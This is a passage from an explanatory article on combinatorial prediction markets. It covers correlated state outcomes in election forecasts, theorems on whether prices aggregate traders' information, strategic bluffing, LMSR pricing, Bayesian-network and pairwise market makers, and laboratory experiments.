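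A more serious problem is that much joint knowledge is already public. Chernov, Elenev and Song note that people often say Pennsylvania and Michigan vote the same way because both are in the Rust Belt. A trader who knows only this can beat a forecast that treats the two states as independent, but not one that uses past elections. Private joint knowledge should be easier to find where there is no such record, as with a merger that depends on one regulator or a war that depends on one leader.

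In 2024, forecasters with largely the same polls estimated the relationships between states in different ways:

- 538 predicted the correlation between each pair of states from three measures of similarity, according to the method that Good Morning America published.
- Gelman, Goodrich and Han (2024), in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, re-estimated the correlations in *The Economist*'s model.
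- Silver adjusted the state correlations in the middle of the campaign. Silver Bulletin, Silver's site, reported that this raised the chance of an Electoral College split favoring Harris from 0.2% or 0.3% to 0.7%.

Sethi thought the correlations in Silver's model were implausible. The model gave Trump a 30% chance of winning New Hampshire and Harris only a 23% chance of winning Arizona, while the other two models gave Harris a clearly better chance in Arizona than Trump in New Hampshire. This evidence is indirect because these are single-state probabilities, and two models can agree on how states move together but disagree about who is ahead in each. Gelman advised against taking the correlations too seriously in either Silver's model or *The Economist*'s, which Gelman had helped to build.

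Trump then won all seven swing states. Silver's model had given that outcome about 25 times the probability that seven independent coin tosses would. The result is strong evidence that the states were related, but it does little to show which forecaster had the relationships right, because any model that assumed a large polling error shared across states would have done well.

### Do people judge correlations well?

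Even specialists make large mistakes about joint outcomes. In FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, a Trump win in New Jersey lowered Trump's chance of winning Alaska. Gelman found this hard to believe, since a Democratic collapse in New Jersey would hardly help Biden in Alaska. Gelman suspected that the model's builders had added extra uncertainty to each state to keep the national forecast cautious, and that this had side effects in rare cases. When a reader objected that a Trump win in New Jersey had only about a 1% chance and that the model was meant to forecast the presidency, Gelman agreed that the model was fine for that purpose. But a market on joint outcomes also has to price the rare cases.

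Such errors can have serious consequences. Chernov, Elenev and Song point to the models of mortgage defaults that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, which were especially sensitive to their assumptions about correlation. In the two-state example, an overconfident forecaster can do worse than one who ignores the relationship between the states. If the states go the same way 84% of the time, a forecaster who says 99% gets an average log score of −1.438, compared with −1.386 for one who ignores the relationship, because the 99% forecast scores very badly when the states split.

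In principle, a market can cope with traders who misjudge correlations, because better-informed traders profit by correcting them if there is enough money on the other side to make it worthwhile. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes how little play money somebody needed to move conditional prices on the site Manifold, and concludes that people should almost never take such markets seriously. On a combination that few people trade, one careless order can set the price, and a trader who knows better may earn too little to bother correcting it.

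## Can separate markets reveal what traders know only in combination?

One trader may know how two events are related without knowing whether either will happen, but knowledge of how they are related can also be split between traders. Suppose Ann sees the result of one fair coin toss and Ben sees the result of another, and a contract pays $1 if the two coins match. Whichever side Ann sees, Ben's coin has a 50% chance of matching it. The same is true for Ben, so both value the contract at $0.50. The price stays there, although together they know whether the contract will pay.

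Suppose there is also a second contract, which pays $1 if the first coin landed heads. Ann knows how that coin landed, so she buys the contract until its price is close to $1 or sells it until its price is close to zero. Ben infers the first coin's result from the new price, compares it with his own coin, and trades the match contract to its correct value.

| First coin, second coin | Match contract on its own | First-coin contract after Ann trades | Match contract after Ben trades |
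|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads, tails | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Each row ends with a different pair of prices, so an observer who saw neither coin can work out both results from the final prices. Ben needed a market on a single event before he could use what he knew about the combination.

### What a simple market can compute

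*Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) examines which contracts avoid getting stuck. In its model, each of n traders knows one yes-or-no fact. In every round, the traders bid what they think the contract is worth, the market announces the average bid as the price, and everyone updates their estimate. In the paper's version of the coin example, the contract pays if the two traders' facts differ, and its price also stays at $0.50 forever.

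A contract that pays if at least one of two facts is true works much better. If each fact has even odds of being true, a trader whose fact is true bids $1 and a trader whose fact is false bids $0.50. The average bid is $1, $0.75 or $0.50 when two, one or none of the facts are true, so after one round everybody knows what the contract will pay.

This contract is an example of a weighted threshold function. Each fact has a weight, and the contract pays if the weights of the true facts add up to at least 1:

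w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 1.

For "at least one of two", both weights are 1. For "the party wins at least four of seven states", with a different trader informed about each state, every weight is 1/4.

Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that with n traders, the price of a weighted threshold contract always reaches the correct value within n rounds, whatever starting probabilities the traders share. They also found a case that needs at least n/2 rounds, in which each trader knows one digit of one of two binary numbers and the contract pays if the sum of the numbers overflows. For every yes-or-no contract that is not a weighted threshold contract, some set of starting probabilities leaves the price stuck at $0.50.

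The reason can be seen by placing the four possible combinations of two facts at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the corner where both facts are false from the other three, so "at least one" is a threshold function. The match contract pays at two opposite corners, and no straight line can separate them from the other two because the diagonals joining the two pairs cross at the center of the square. The proof uses this crossing point to choose starting probabilities under which each trader's fact is equally likely to be true whether or not the contract pays, so no trader's own fact helps predict the payment.

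### Traders who plan ahead

The model of Feigenbaum and colleagues assumes that everyone bids honestly in every round. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) studies a few large traders who consider how each trade will affect their later profits. Ostrovsky calls a contract non-separable if, for some starting probabilities, all traders must agree on one value whatever each has seen, even though their pooled information would sometimes give a different value. All other contracts are separable. The match contract is non-separable because Ann and Ben always agree on $0.50 and the true value is never $0.50.

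If a contract is separable, its price in every equilibrium approaches the value that traders would give it if they pooled everything they knew. In an equilibrium, no trader could expect to earn more by changing strategy alone. The beliefs of an onlooker who updates after every trade must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still in doubt, at least one trader would have private information that made the price look wrong. That trader could expect to earn some fixed amount by correcting the price at any of an endless series of later turns. A trader who maximizes profit would take one of those opportunities, so the doubt can't last.

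Separable contracts include any contract that pays in exactly one joint outcome, and any contract whose payment rises with a weighted sum of the traders' facts. So "both coins land heads" is separable, even though "the coins match" isn't. The "both heads" contract starts at $0.25. Ann moves it to $0.50 if she saw heads and to zero if she saw tails. If it's at $0.50, Ben moves it to $1 if he saw heads and to zero if he saw tails.

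But if Ann saw tails, the price of "both heads" is already zero and Ben has no reason to trade. That price is correct, but an onlooker can't tell whether the coins match.

The match contract also works if the coins aren't exactly fair. Suppose each lands heads 60% of the time. Ann and Ben then each value the match contract at $0.60 after seeing heads and $0.40 after seeing tails. The average of their bids is $0.60 if both saw heads, $0.40 if both saw tails and $0.50 if they saw different results, so one round of bidding reveals whether the coins match. More generally, Ostrovsky notes that in a market with an automated market maker, almost any starting probabilities lead to correct prices even for non-separable contracts, as long as traders don't randomize their trades. He leaves open what happens if they do.

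In practice, a near tie is almost as bad as an exact one. If the coins land heads 51% of the time, Ann's two possible bids are $0.51 and $0.49. A two-cent bid-ask spread or a few careless orders would hide the difference.

### Contracts that answer the question

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) sets two conditions for an informative set of contracts. Prices must reach the values that the traders' pooled information implies, and the market's organizer must be able to work out the probability of the event of interest from those prices. A contract that always pays $1 meets the first condition because its price is always correct, but that price reveals nothing about what the traders know.

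Their main example replaces the coins with an election. A caucus-goer in Iowa knows whether a candidate will win the state's caucus but not how this will affect the general election. An analyst in Washington knows whether the candidate must win or lose Iowa to become president, but not the Iowa result. If the four combinations of these facts are equally likely at the start, both people value a contract on the presidency at $0.50. If there is also a contract on Iowa, the caucus-goer trades it, and the analyst sees the price change and trades the presidential contract to its correct value.

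The analyst knows only how the two results are related, and this knowledge affects a price even though neither contract is on a combination. But the presidential price doesn't reveal the relationship. Suppose the caucus-goer is only 70% sure of a win and moves the Iowa price to $0.70. An analyst who knows that the two results will be the same then moves the presidential price to $0.70. An onlooker who sees both prices at $0.70 can't tell whether the results are linked or whether somebody had separate good news about the general election. By the Fréchet bounds, the chance that the candidate wins both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. And if the Iowa price had stayed at $0.50, the analyst would have had no reason to trade, just like the trader who knew only that states A and B tend to go the same way.

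An organizer who doesn't know what information each trader has needs many contracts. Chen and colleagues proved that only a complete market, one that allows any bet on the joint outcomes, is informative about every event whatever the traders know. Restricting the question to one event doesn't help much. The market then needs at least one contract fewer than the number of joint outcomes in which the event happens or the number in which it doesn't, whichever is smaller. A party can win at least four of seven swing states in 64 ways and fall short in 64 ways, so a market guaranteed to be informative about that one event needs at least 63 contracts.

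An organizer who knows exactly what kind of information each trader has may need only one contract. For the two coins, a contract could pay $1 if the first is heads plus $2 if the second is heads, so each joint outcome pays a different amount: $0, $1, $2 or $3. The price starts at $1.50. Ann, who sees the first coin, moves it to $2 for heads or $1 for tails, and Ben, who sees the second, moves it to the final value. *Designing Informative Securities* generalizes this by assigning a different power of ten to each possible piece of private information. The contract pays the sum of the powers for the pieces traders actually have, so the digits of the final price identify what each trader saw. This works when the pooled information is enough to determine the outcome.

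Such a contract would look strange to traders, and organizers rarely know what each trader knows. Chen and colleagues also warn against offering more contracts than traders can keep track of. They recommend a few natural contracts, some of which may cover events that don't interest the organizer, as the Iowa contract did. Choosing the smallest informative set from a fixed menu is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

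### Waiting and bluffing

So far Ann has traded as soon as she could. If she can trade again later, waiting may pay better.

Suppose the only contract is the match contract, the coins land heads 60% of the time, and an LMSR market maker with b = 100 opens it at the correct price of $0.52. Ann trades first, then Ben, then Ann again. If Ann trades honestly on her first turn, she moves the price to $0.60 or $0.40 and earns an average of $1.93. Ben can then work out both coins and earns an average of $67.30. If Ann does nothing on her first turn, Ben earns an average of $1.93 and she earns an average of $67.30.

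Two traders' information can also give each a reason to trade first. Suppose each has a private poll that picks the winner of an even race 80% of the time, and the polls' errors are unrelated. The first to trade earns $19.27 on average and the second earns $12.65, because the first trade has already moved the price most of the way.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. For someone predicting rain, a barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, since neither is much help alone but rain is likely when they are close together.

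Chen and Waggoner proved that if traders' information is strictly substitutable, in a strong sense that also covers partly revealed information, they rush to reveal it in every equilibrium. If it is strictly complementary in the same sense, they delay as long as possible. The results hold for one market with an automated market maker, and only if traders can infer each other's information from honest prices. They can't do this when the information consists of exactly fair coin flips.

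Joint information split between people tends to be complementary, which is the kind traders hold back. The market's operator can't always solve this by changing the pricing formula. Chen and Waggoner show that the results of two independent coins are complements under every such formula if each coin lands heads between 25% and 75% of the time. The formula matters more for the polls. Under the LMSR, information whose errors are unrelated is always substitutable. Under a rule based on squared errors, two polls that are each right 80% of the time can become complements if the favorite already has a 90% chance, because one bad poll barely changes the forecast but two can change it sharply.

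Traders can also trade dishonestly, which is worse than waiting. In 2008, Dimitrov and Sami proved that when two partly informed traders use an LMSR market, trading honestly at every turn isn't an equilibrium under general conditions. Each trader may gain by misleading the other and then correcting the resulting errors.

Linked markets give a bluffer more to gain. In the fair-coin example, suppose there are LMSR markets with b = 100 on both the first coin and the match, and Ann saw heads. If she trades honestly, she earns about $69 on the first-coin contract and Ben earns about $69 on the match contract. Suppose instead that she sells the first-coin contract down to $0.10 and Ben takes this price at face value.

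1. Ben also saw heads, so he thinks there is only a 10% chance of a match and sells the match contract down to $0.10.
2. Ann sees his trade and works out that he saw heads, because after tails he would have bought.
3. She buys the match contract from $0.10 up to nearly $1, earning about $230.
4. She buys back the first-coin contract. The false trade and its correction together earn the same $69 as an honest trade.

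Ann makes about $300 in total and Ben loses about $161. The false trade in the first market cost her nothing because nobody else traded there before she reversed it.

If Ann can trade again after Ben, he would soon learn not to believe early prices, so honest early trading can't be an equilibrium here. But Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan extend Ostrovsky's theorem to sets of contracts, and these two contracts are separable as a set. If Ben agrees with Ann on the first coin's price, he must know what she saw, and he can then price the match exactly. In any equilibrium with infinitely many turns, both prices must therefore end up correct, however much Ann bluffs.

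Competition makes bluffing risky. If another person who saw the first coin corrects its price before Ben trades, Ann loses about $161 and misleads nobody. An operator can also pay less for later trades. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, showed that with this discounting, prices in a single LMSR market converge to the value implied by traders' pooled information, at a rate that depends on the size of the discount. But a modest discount doesn't remove the reason to wait, since with the 60% coins, Ann would still prefer to wait unless her later payment shrank by about 97%.

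Bluffing manipulates information, whereas outcome manipulation interferes with the event itself, for example when employees sabotage a result that their company's market is forecasting. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller treat the two separately in *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives*, their slides on later work by Dimitrov and Sami. A trader who holds contracts in several linked markets has more ways to profit from either.

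### Assumptions that real markets break

Most of these theorems assume that traders start from the same probabilities and that everybody knows what kind of information the others have. Ben can rely on the first-coin price only if he knows that the person who moved it had seen the coin. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that the buyer was guessing, he can infer only an 85% chance of heads from a price near $1, and he moves the match contract to $0.85 or $0.15. In a real election market, the analyst can't be sure whether a jump in the Iowa price came from a well-connected caucus-goer or an excited supporter.

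Traders also need enough money. Feigenbaum and colleagues put no limit on credit, but Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015) point out in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* that traders have limited budgets in almost all prediction markets. With b = 100, Ann needs about $161 to move the first-coin price from $0.50 to $0.90. If she has only $50, she can move it to about $0.70, even though she is certain. Unless Ben knows Ann's budget, he can't tell whether she is certain or has more money and thinks heads has a 70% chance. Devanur and colleagues proved that budgets add up in separate LMSR markets, so ten people with $5 each and the same belief can move a price as far as one person with $50. But they also cite a result by Fortnow and Sami that, in markets more generally, a trader with a small budget may not even move prices toward their own beliefs.

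The theorems about eventual convergence also assume patient traders. Ostrovsky's main model fits infinitely many ever-shorter trading periods into a fixed time, so traders always have another chance to correct a price. A real market closes after a finite number of trades, so if Ann waits until the last minute, Ben may not have time to react. Feigenbaum and colleagues also ignore the cost of tying up money until a contract pays.

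Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that even with separable contracts, prices may not reflect all the traders' information if some traders can't settle on one probability and dislike that kind of uncertainty. The market maker's opening price can then affect the final forecast, even though the market maker has no information about the event.

Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan observe that real markets with a few simple contracts have forecast well, although their theorems use a stricter standard, that prices reveal all of the traders' information. Traders can also seek more information. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) let traders buy extra information in every period and found that as it gets cheaper, nearly all contracts come to reflect what the traders know, whatever they knew at first. In the match market with fair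 coins, someone who knew the answer could earn about $69 when the price was $0.50, so Ann should be willing to pay anything less than that to learn how Ben's coin landed.

Someone still has to create the contracts that connect one trader's knowledge to another's. Sadzik and Woolnough (2023), in *Cuban Oranges and Rotten Cucumbers*, identify conditions under which competition gives informed traders no incentive to issue the assets that would complete a market. If nobody profits from listing the missing contract, an organizer who wants the answer will have to list it.

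## How does a combinatorial market price every joint outcome at once?

A combinatorial market opens with a price on every joint outcome, so the organizer doesn't have to guess which combinations traders know something about, as they would if they listed contracts one at a time. Hanson's LMSR makes this possible and caps the organizer's losses.

### The formula

The market maker keeps a count, qᵢ, of the contracts it has sold on each joint outcome i. The cost function turns all the counts into one number:

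C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ ÷ b).

A trader whose purchases change the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a contract is the rate at which this cost rises as the trader buys more of it:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ ÷ b) ÷ Σ exp(qⱼ ÷ b).

These prices are always positive and add up to $1, so they form a probability distribution over the joint outcomes. Marginal and conditional prices come from the same distribution, which rules out arbitrage inside the market.

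Buying x contracts on an event multiplies by exp(x ÷ b) the price of every joint outcome in which the event happens. All the prices then shrink by the same factor so that they add up to $1 again.

### A trade on the combination alone

In the two-state example, b = 100 and all four joint outcomes open at $0.25. A trader has no idea who will win either state but thinks there is an 84% chance that they go the same way. The trader buys 165.8 contracts each on "both" and "neither", which multiplies those two prices by 5.25 before the rescaling. The purchase costs 100 ln 3.125 = $113.94.

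| Result | Price before | Price after | Contracts held | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins both | 0.25 | 0.42 | 165.8 | +$51.88 |
| Wins only A | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | −$113.94 |
| Wins only B | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | −$113.94 |
| Wins neither | 0.25 | 0.42 | 165.8 | +$51.88 |

By the trader's own estimate, the average profit is 0.84 × $51.88 − 0.16 × $113.94, or about $25, which is b times the 0.253 nats of mutual information calculated earlier. The prices of "wins A" and "wins B" are both still 0.42 + 0.08 = $0.50, so someone who watched only those two prices would not know that anyone had traded.

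Each entry in the last column equals b ln(new price ÷ old price) for the outcome that happens. If a second trader learns that the party has won both states and pushes "both" from $0.42 almost to $1, that trader makes 100 ln(1 ÷ 0.42) = $86.75. Because logarithms add, the two traders together make $138.63, the same as one trader would have made by moving the price from $0.25 to $1. However many people trade, the market maker's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices of the outcome that happens.

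Since no price can exceed $1, the market maker's loss can't exceed b ln N when N outcomes open at equal prices. Here the cap is 100 ln 4 = $138.63. Opening at unequal prices raises the cap, because the price of an unlikely outcome has further to rise. If one outcome opened at a cent, the market maker could lose $460.52.

With n yes-or-no events, N is 2ⁿ and the loss cap is n × b ln 2, or $69.31 per event in this example. Separate LMSR markets on the same events would have the same total cap. An organizer willing to run 50 separate state markets, at a possible loss of $3,466, could therefore offer every combination of the 50 states with the same maximum loss, but would have difficulty computing the prices.

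### What a conditional bet leaves alone

Suppose the next trader thinks the party has a 90% chance of winning B if it wins A, while current prices imply 84%. The trader moves "both" from $0.42 to $0.45 and "only A" from $0.08 to $0.05. The trader makes $6.90 if the party wins both states, loses $47.00 if it wins only A, and breaks even if it loses A.

The price of A is still $0.50, and the chance of winning B after losing A is still 16%. Hanson proved in 2007 that under the LMSR, a bet on one event given another never changes the probability of the condition. This follows from writing the price as pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − C) ÷ b). The bet costs nothing up front, so C stays the same. It involves no contracts on "only B" or "neither", so their counts stay the same too. Their prices therefore don't change, and neither does the price of A, which is $1 minus their sum.

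Hanson also proved that among market scoring rules only the logarithmic version has this property. Under a rule based on squared errors, the same bet would have pushed the price of A from $0.50 to about $0.48, although the trader had no information about A. Someone who knew about A would then have had to correct the price, and the organizer would have paid for the correction.

Three numbers determine the joint distribution over results in the two states: the chance of winning A, the chance of winning B given a win in A, and the chance of winning B given a loss in A. Under the LMSR, a pollster in state A can change the first number and an expert on how the two electorates resemble each other can change the other two, each without affecting the other's numbers.

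In the example, the price of B had to rise from $0.50 to $0.53 because B had become more likely in one case and no less likely in the other.

The bet on "same result" left both marginals at $0.50 only because the prices were symmetric. If the party had a 70% chance in A and a 60% chance in B, and the prices treated the states as independent, buying "same result" up to 84% would raise A to about 75% and B to about 72%. To strengthen the link without changing either marginal, the trader would need two conditional bets, one raising the chance of B if the party wins A and one lowering it if the party loses A.

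### Why exact prices are hard to compute

The sum in the price formula has one term for every joint outcome, so twenty yes-or-no events need about a million terms. Programs that list every outcome are limited to about 20 related events, according to *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012).

*A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) cites a 2008 proof that exact LMSR pricing is #P-hard even when traders bet only on pairs of events. A fast method for a #P-hard problem could also quickly count the solutions of any logic puzzle, and nobody has found one. Suppose traders have bought huge numbers of contracts on each of many statements like "the party wins Ohio or Iowa". If the statements can all be true together, nearly all the weight falls on the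 outcomes that satisfy every one of them, so computing the sum amounts to counting those outcomes.

The simplest workaround is to divide the events into groups of 20 or fewer and allow bets on any combination within a group but none across groups. A market on 50 states would then have no price for many pairs of states. Another option is to estimate the sum from a random sample of outcomes, as Yahoo did for its basketball game. According to Dudík and colleagues, the estimated prices fluctuate, which annoys traders and makes the market maker's loss harder to control.

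### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network stores a joint distribution as a graph. Each event has arrows coming from its "parents", the few events it depends on directly, and the network stores the event's probability for each combination of its parents' results. If 50 states formed a chain in which each state's result depended directly only on the one before it, the network would need 99 numbers instead of more than a quadrillion.

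Traders can make bets that the graph can't represent. For example, if a network links Wisconsin to Michigan and to Pennsylvania, and each linked pair votes the same way 84% of the time, then Michigan and Pennsylvania vote the same way 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. A trader who thinks this figure should also be 84% can't record that belief without a third link, between Michigan and Pennsylvania.

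Pennock and Xia (2011), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, showed that a network can always record a trade without new links if all the events in the contract are directly linked to one another. They also proved that a network can do this for bets on every single event only if it links all the parents of each event. For example, suppose that a storm and a strike are independent and that either can delay a delivery. Buying "the delivery is late" raises the chance of each. It also makes the two dependent, because a storm would explain the delay without a strike, so the network needs a link between them.

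Pennock and Xia extend an earlier market design for tournaments, which put each game in a network with the games that feed into it. Traders could bet that a team would win a certain game, or combine that with a bet on the game before it. But Kroer and colleagues point out that such restricted designs can't handle comparisons like "Duke wins more games than Cornell".

Sun and colleagues also solved the problem of keeping track of traders' money. Someone who buys "pays $10 if A" and later "pays $10 if not A" is sure to receive $10, but a simple system would lock that money up until the result. To release it, the market has to find the outcome in which the trader would end up with the least. Each trade changes the trader's assets by b ln(new price ÷ old price), so the assets break into the same small pieces as the probabilities, and the software can find the worst outcome without listing every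 outcome. With $100 and b = 100, for example, a new trader could move the 84% conditional probability anywhere between 31% and 94%.

The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on the network's treewidth, which is roughly the number of events one would have to merge to turn the graph into a tree. The largest table has about 2,000 entries at a treewidth of 10 and about two million at 20. Sun and colleagues tested random networks of 30 to 960 events and found that the number of events mattered little. Updates were quick at a treewidth of 10 and noticeably slower at 20.

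They also simulated 100 traders in a 37-event market that rejected any trade arriving during an update. It rejected 4% of trades when they arrived at 8 a minute and 14.3% at 30 a minute. Intrade had averaged 13 trades a minute on Super Tuesday, the busiest day of the US primaries. The prototype ran in MATLAB, and faster software would reject fewer trades.

If a bet involves events that the network doesn't link directly, Sun and colleagues suggest using the closest distribution the network can represent. This keeps what the bet implies about the linked events and discards the rest. They warn that this approach may confuse traders, who would see different prices from the ones they had just set.

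### Can starting from independence do harm?

Hanson announced this work in a 2012 blog post, *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, and conceded that the best answers to real questions don't fit a low-treewidth network. In the comments, someone on the project's side explained that prices would usually start with every event independent and stay that way until a trader added a correlation. The commenter argued that it was hard to see how this could be worse than a market that forces all events to remain independent.

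A reader accepted that but thought this could still go badly, because US election results are far from independent and letting people add correlations until the network was full could produce very strange models.

The project's argument holds for the joint forecast as a whole if the added link is accurate. Adding the correct link between A and B to independent prices raises the average log score by 0.253 nats regardless of the other events, though the forecast of a particular combination can still get worse.

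Suppose a third state, C, votes the opposite way from A 84% of the time and the opposite way from B 84% of the time, and that every state is 50-50. The true chance that the party wins all three or loses all three is 8%, while treating the states as independent gives 25%. If the network has room for the link between A and B but not for the links to C, the price rises to 42%, even further from the truth. States in a presidential election mostly move in the same direction, so missing links there would more often leave the forecast between independence and the truth. Including only some of the links is more likely to make the price worse when events offset each other, as when rival companies compete for the same contract.

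### Separate markets and automatic arbitrage

Dudík and colleagues' market maker runs a separate small LMSR for each event, each pair of events that somebody asks about, and each larger combination, instead of keeping one joint distribution. A new market on a pair opens at the product of the two events' prices. A new market on a larger combination opens at the lowest price among the events and pairs it contains.

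After each trade, the market maker looks for contradictions between these markets and makes the arbitrage trades itself. It checks three kinds of rule:

- The prices for a pair must add up to the single-event prices, and a larger combination can't cost more than any event in it.
- The chance that at least one of several events happens must be at least the sum of their single prices minus the sum of their pair prices. The same holds for any smaller selection from those events.
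- That chance can't exceed the sum of the single prices minus the prices of enough pairs to connect all the events.

Suppose a contract on winning each of three states trades at $0.50, and a contract on winning both states in any pair trades at $0.42. The second rule, applied to just two of the states, gives "wins at least one" a minimum price of 1.00 − 0.42 = $0.58. The third rule gives it a maximum of 1.50 − 0.84 = $0.66. If traders push the price up to $0.70, the market maker sells that contract and buys the related ones until the prices satisfy the rules.

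The rules find every contradiction in this example, but they don't when there are more events, so some arbitrage can remain. Each additional market also raises the operator's maximum loss, whereas a single LMSR over all the joint outcomes has one cap from the start. Profits from automatic arbitrage offset part of this extra risk, and the operator can reduce it further by setting a smaller b for complicated combinations.

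To test the design, Dudík and colleagues used more than 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people gave in a Princeton survey before the 2008 US presidential election. They turned each estimate into a simulated trader who had a fixed budget and traded once. An exact LMSR could run only on a smaller set covering ten states. On that set, the new design forecast much better than separate markets, except at budgets near $1. It roughly matched the LMSR on the log score and beat it on a score based on squared errors.

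The LMSR did worse when budgets were large, because one overconfident trader could push a price close to $0 or $1 and leave it there. The new design pulled such prices back into line with the others. But the survey respondents never saw prices. In a live market, other traders would have had a reason to correct those errors, so the test probably understates how well the LMSR would do.

Kroer and colleagues later combined these quick checks with the slower integer programs, which search for all remaining arbitrage. Their software also identifies contracts that the results so far have decided and fixes their prices at $0 or $1. This improved forecasts even when the full search was too slow to finish.

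In both designs, joint information has to come from traders. If people have bought only single-state contracts, a pair has no price until somebody asks for one, and that price starts as the product of the two single-state prices, as if the states were independent. An LMSR over all the joint outcomes quotes a price for the pair from the beginning, but that price is the same product if the market opens with independent prices and nobody trades on the combination.

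### One number for each pair

*ParlayMarket* returns to a single joint distribution but allows it only one number for each event and one for each pair:

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't, θᵢ raises or lowers the probability of event i, and Wᵢⱼ links events i and j. In the two-state example, with prices of 0.42, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.42, each θ is −1.66 and W is 3.32. If W were zero, the two states' results would be independent. With M events, the market stores M + M(M − 1) ÷ 2 numbers, or 1,275 for 50 states.

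After each trade, the market maker compares its old price with the one the trade implies and slightly adjusts the numbers behind all its prices to reduce the difference. A bet on one parlay therefore changes the quotes on all related contracts. Prices eventually settle near the pairwise distribution that best fits the traders' information.

A pairwise distribution can't represent a pattern that exists only among three or more events. In the earlier example, with each state at $0.50 and each pair at $0.25, the party's chance of winning at least two of three states could be 25%, 50% or 75%, but this formula always gives 50%. If a better-informed trader buys "wins all three", the market maker can respond only by changing the single-event and pair prices, which were already right.

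The paper's bound on the market maker's expected loss is the sum of the cost of learning the correlations, which grows at most with M², and a small amount for each further round of trading. Because of the second part, the bound isn't fixed like b ln N. If the market maker ran a separate LMSR for every parlay, its possible loss would grow exponentially with the number of events.

*ParlayMarket* also argues that any market maker's worst-case loss must grow at least quadratically with M, because the market maker pays for each of the M(M − 1) ÷ 2 correlations separately. The LMSR over all joint outcomes is a counterexample, since its loss never exceeds M × b ln 2. The argument adds up the value of the pairs as if they never overlapped, but M yes-or-no results can't contain more than M ln 2 nats of information in total. The pairwise design's advantage is therefore computational, and an exact LMSR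 would put less money at risk.

In simulations with four to nine correlated events, traders bet on every possible parlay equally often. The pairwise market maker's total loss per round stayed almost constant as the number of events grew, while separate LMSRs for each parlay lost more and more. When traders could bet only on single events, the pairwise design lost more than every alternative. Those bets gave it too little information to estimate the links between events, so it mispriced the parlays.

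These simulations favored the design in that all the dependence among outcomes was between pairs, and the informed traders knew the exact probability of every parlay.

### One market for each combination

A later paper, *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026), takes a different approach from *ParlayMarket*. It keeps a separate LMSR market for each combination that people trade, and builds each one on the markets for the smaller combinations inside it. The opening price of "wins A and B" is therefore the product of the current prices of A and B, and it moves whenever they do.

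This stops the market maker from paying for the same information twice. Take the forecaster from the earlier example, who gives the party a 60% chance in each state and a 50% chance of winning both. With b = 100, this is what the forecaster earns if the party does win both:

| Market | Payment under LOPMM | Payment from unconnected markets |
|---|---|---|
| Wins A | $18.23 (0.50 to 0.60) | $18.23 (0.50 to 0.60) |
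| Wins B | $18.23 (0.50 to 0.60) | $18.23 (0.50 to 0.60) |
| Wins both | $32.85 (0.36 to 0.50) | $69.31 (0.25 to 0.50) |
| **Total** | **$69.31** | **$105.78** |

The LOPMM pays the same total as an LMSR over all four joint outcomes would. If the forecaster had thought the states were independent, the pair market would have paid nothing.

Moshrefi and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows no faster than M² if traders report honestly and most bets have few legs. If each event is also closely related to only a limited number of others, the expected loss grows in proportion to M.

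They then replayed recorded Kalshi trades from 83 basketball games with b = 10. Offering parlays through unconnected markets would have cost $174,050 more than running the single-event markets alone, while LOPMM would have made $31. LOPMM did better in 64 of the games. The bettors had originally responded to Kalshi's prices, and the researchers had to fill in most of each bettor's beliefs from a single traded price. The result is therefore strong evidence that connecting the markets saves money on the same bets, but weaker evidence of how LOPMM would fare against bettors who could see its prices.

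The design handles long parlays poorly because the work needed for a quote is proportional to 4ᵐ, where m is the number of legs. That makes about 65,000 steps for eight legs and a trillion for twenty. The replay left out parlays with more than eight legs, which made up only 0.6% of the basketball trades. But they made up about 30% of parlay trades across all of Kalshi in one week of September 2026.

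The separate markets can also contradict each other. If traders have set each of three states to $0.50 and each pair to $0.42, and nobody has yet traded the three together, LOPMM's formula gives a price of about $0.45 for winning all three. That is more than the $0.42 for winning any given pair, so no probability distribution could produce both prices. Moshrefi and colleagues leave open how to stop traders from repeatedly taking money from the operator through cycles of individually valid trades.

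## Did traders in laboratory experiments put joint information into prices?

A market maker can quote a price for every joint outcome, but the prices contain no information until informed traders move them. A laboratory is the easiest place to check whether they do, because the experimenter chooses the true joint distribution and gives each trader a private hint about it. The experimenter can then calculate the full-information forecast, which is the one someone would make after seeing every hint. The distance between that forecast and the closing prices measures how much of their information the traders failed to put into prices.

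With many joint outcomes, market makers and polls came closer to the full-information forecast than order books did. But in the experiment with the most detailed results, prices were poor under every method, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from knowledge of the correlations.

### Six students and 256 outcomes

DARPA, which had funded the Policy Analysis Market, also paid for an experiment on whether such a market could work. Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, compared six ways of getting a forecast from a small group:

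- simple markets, one for each variable;
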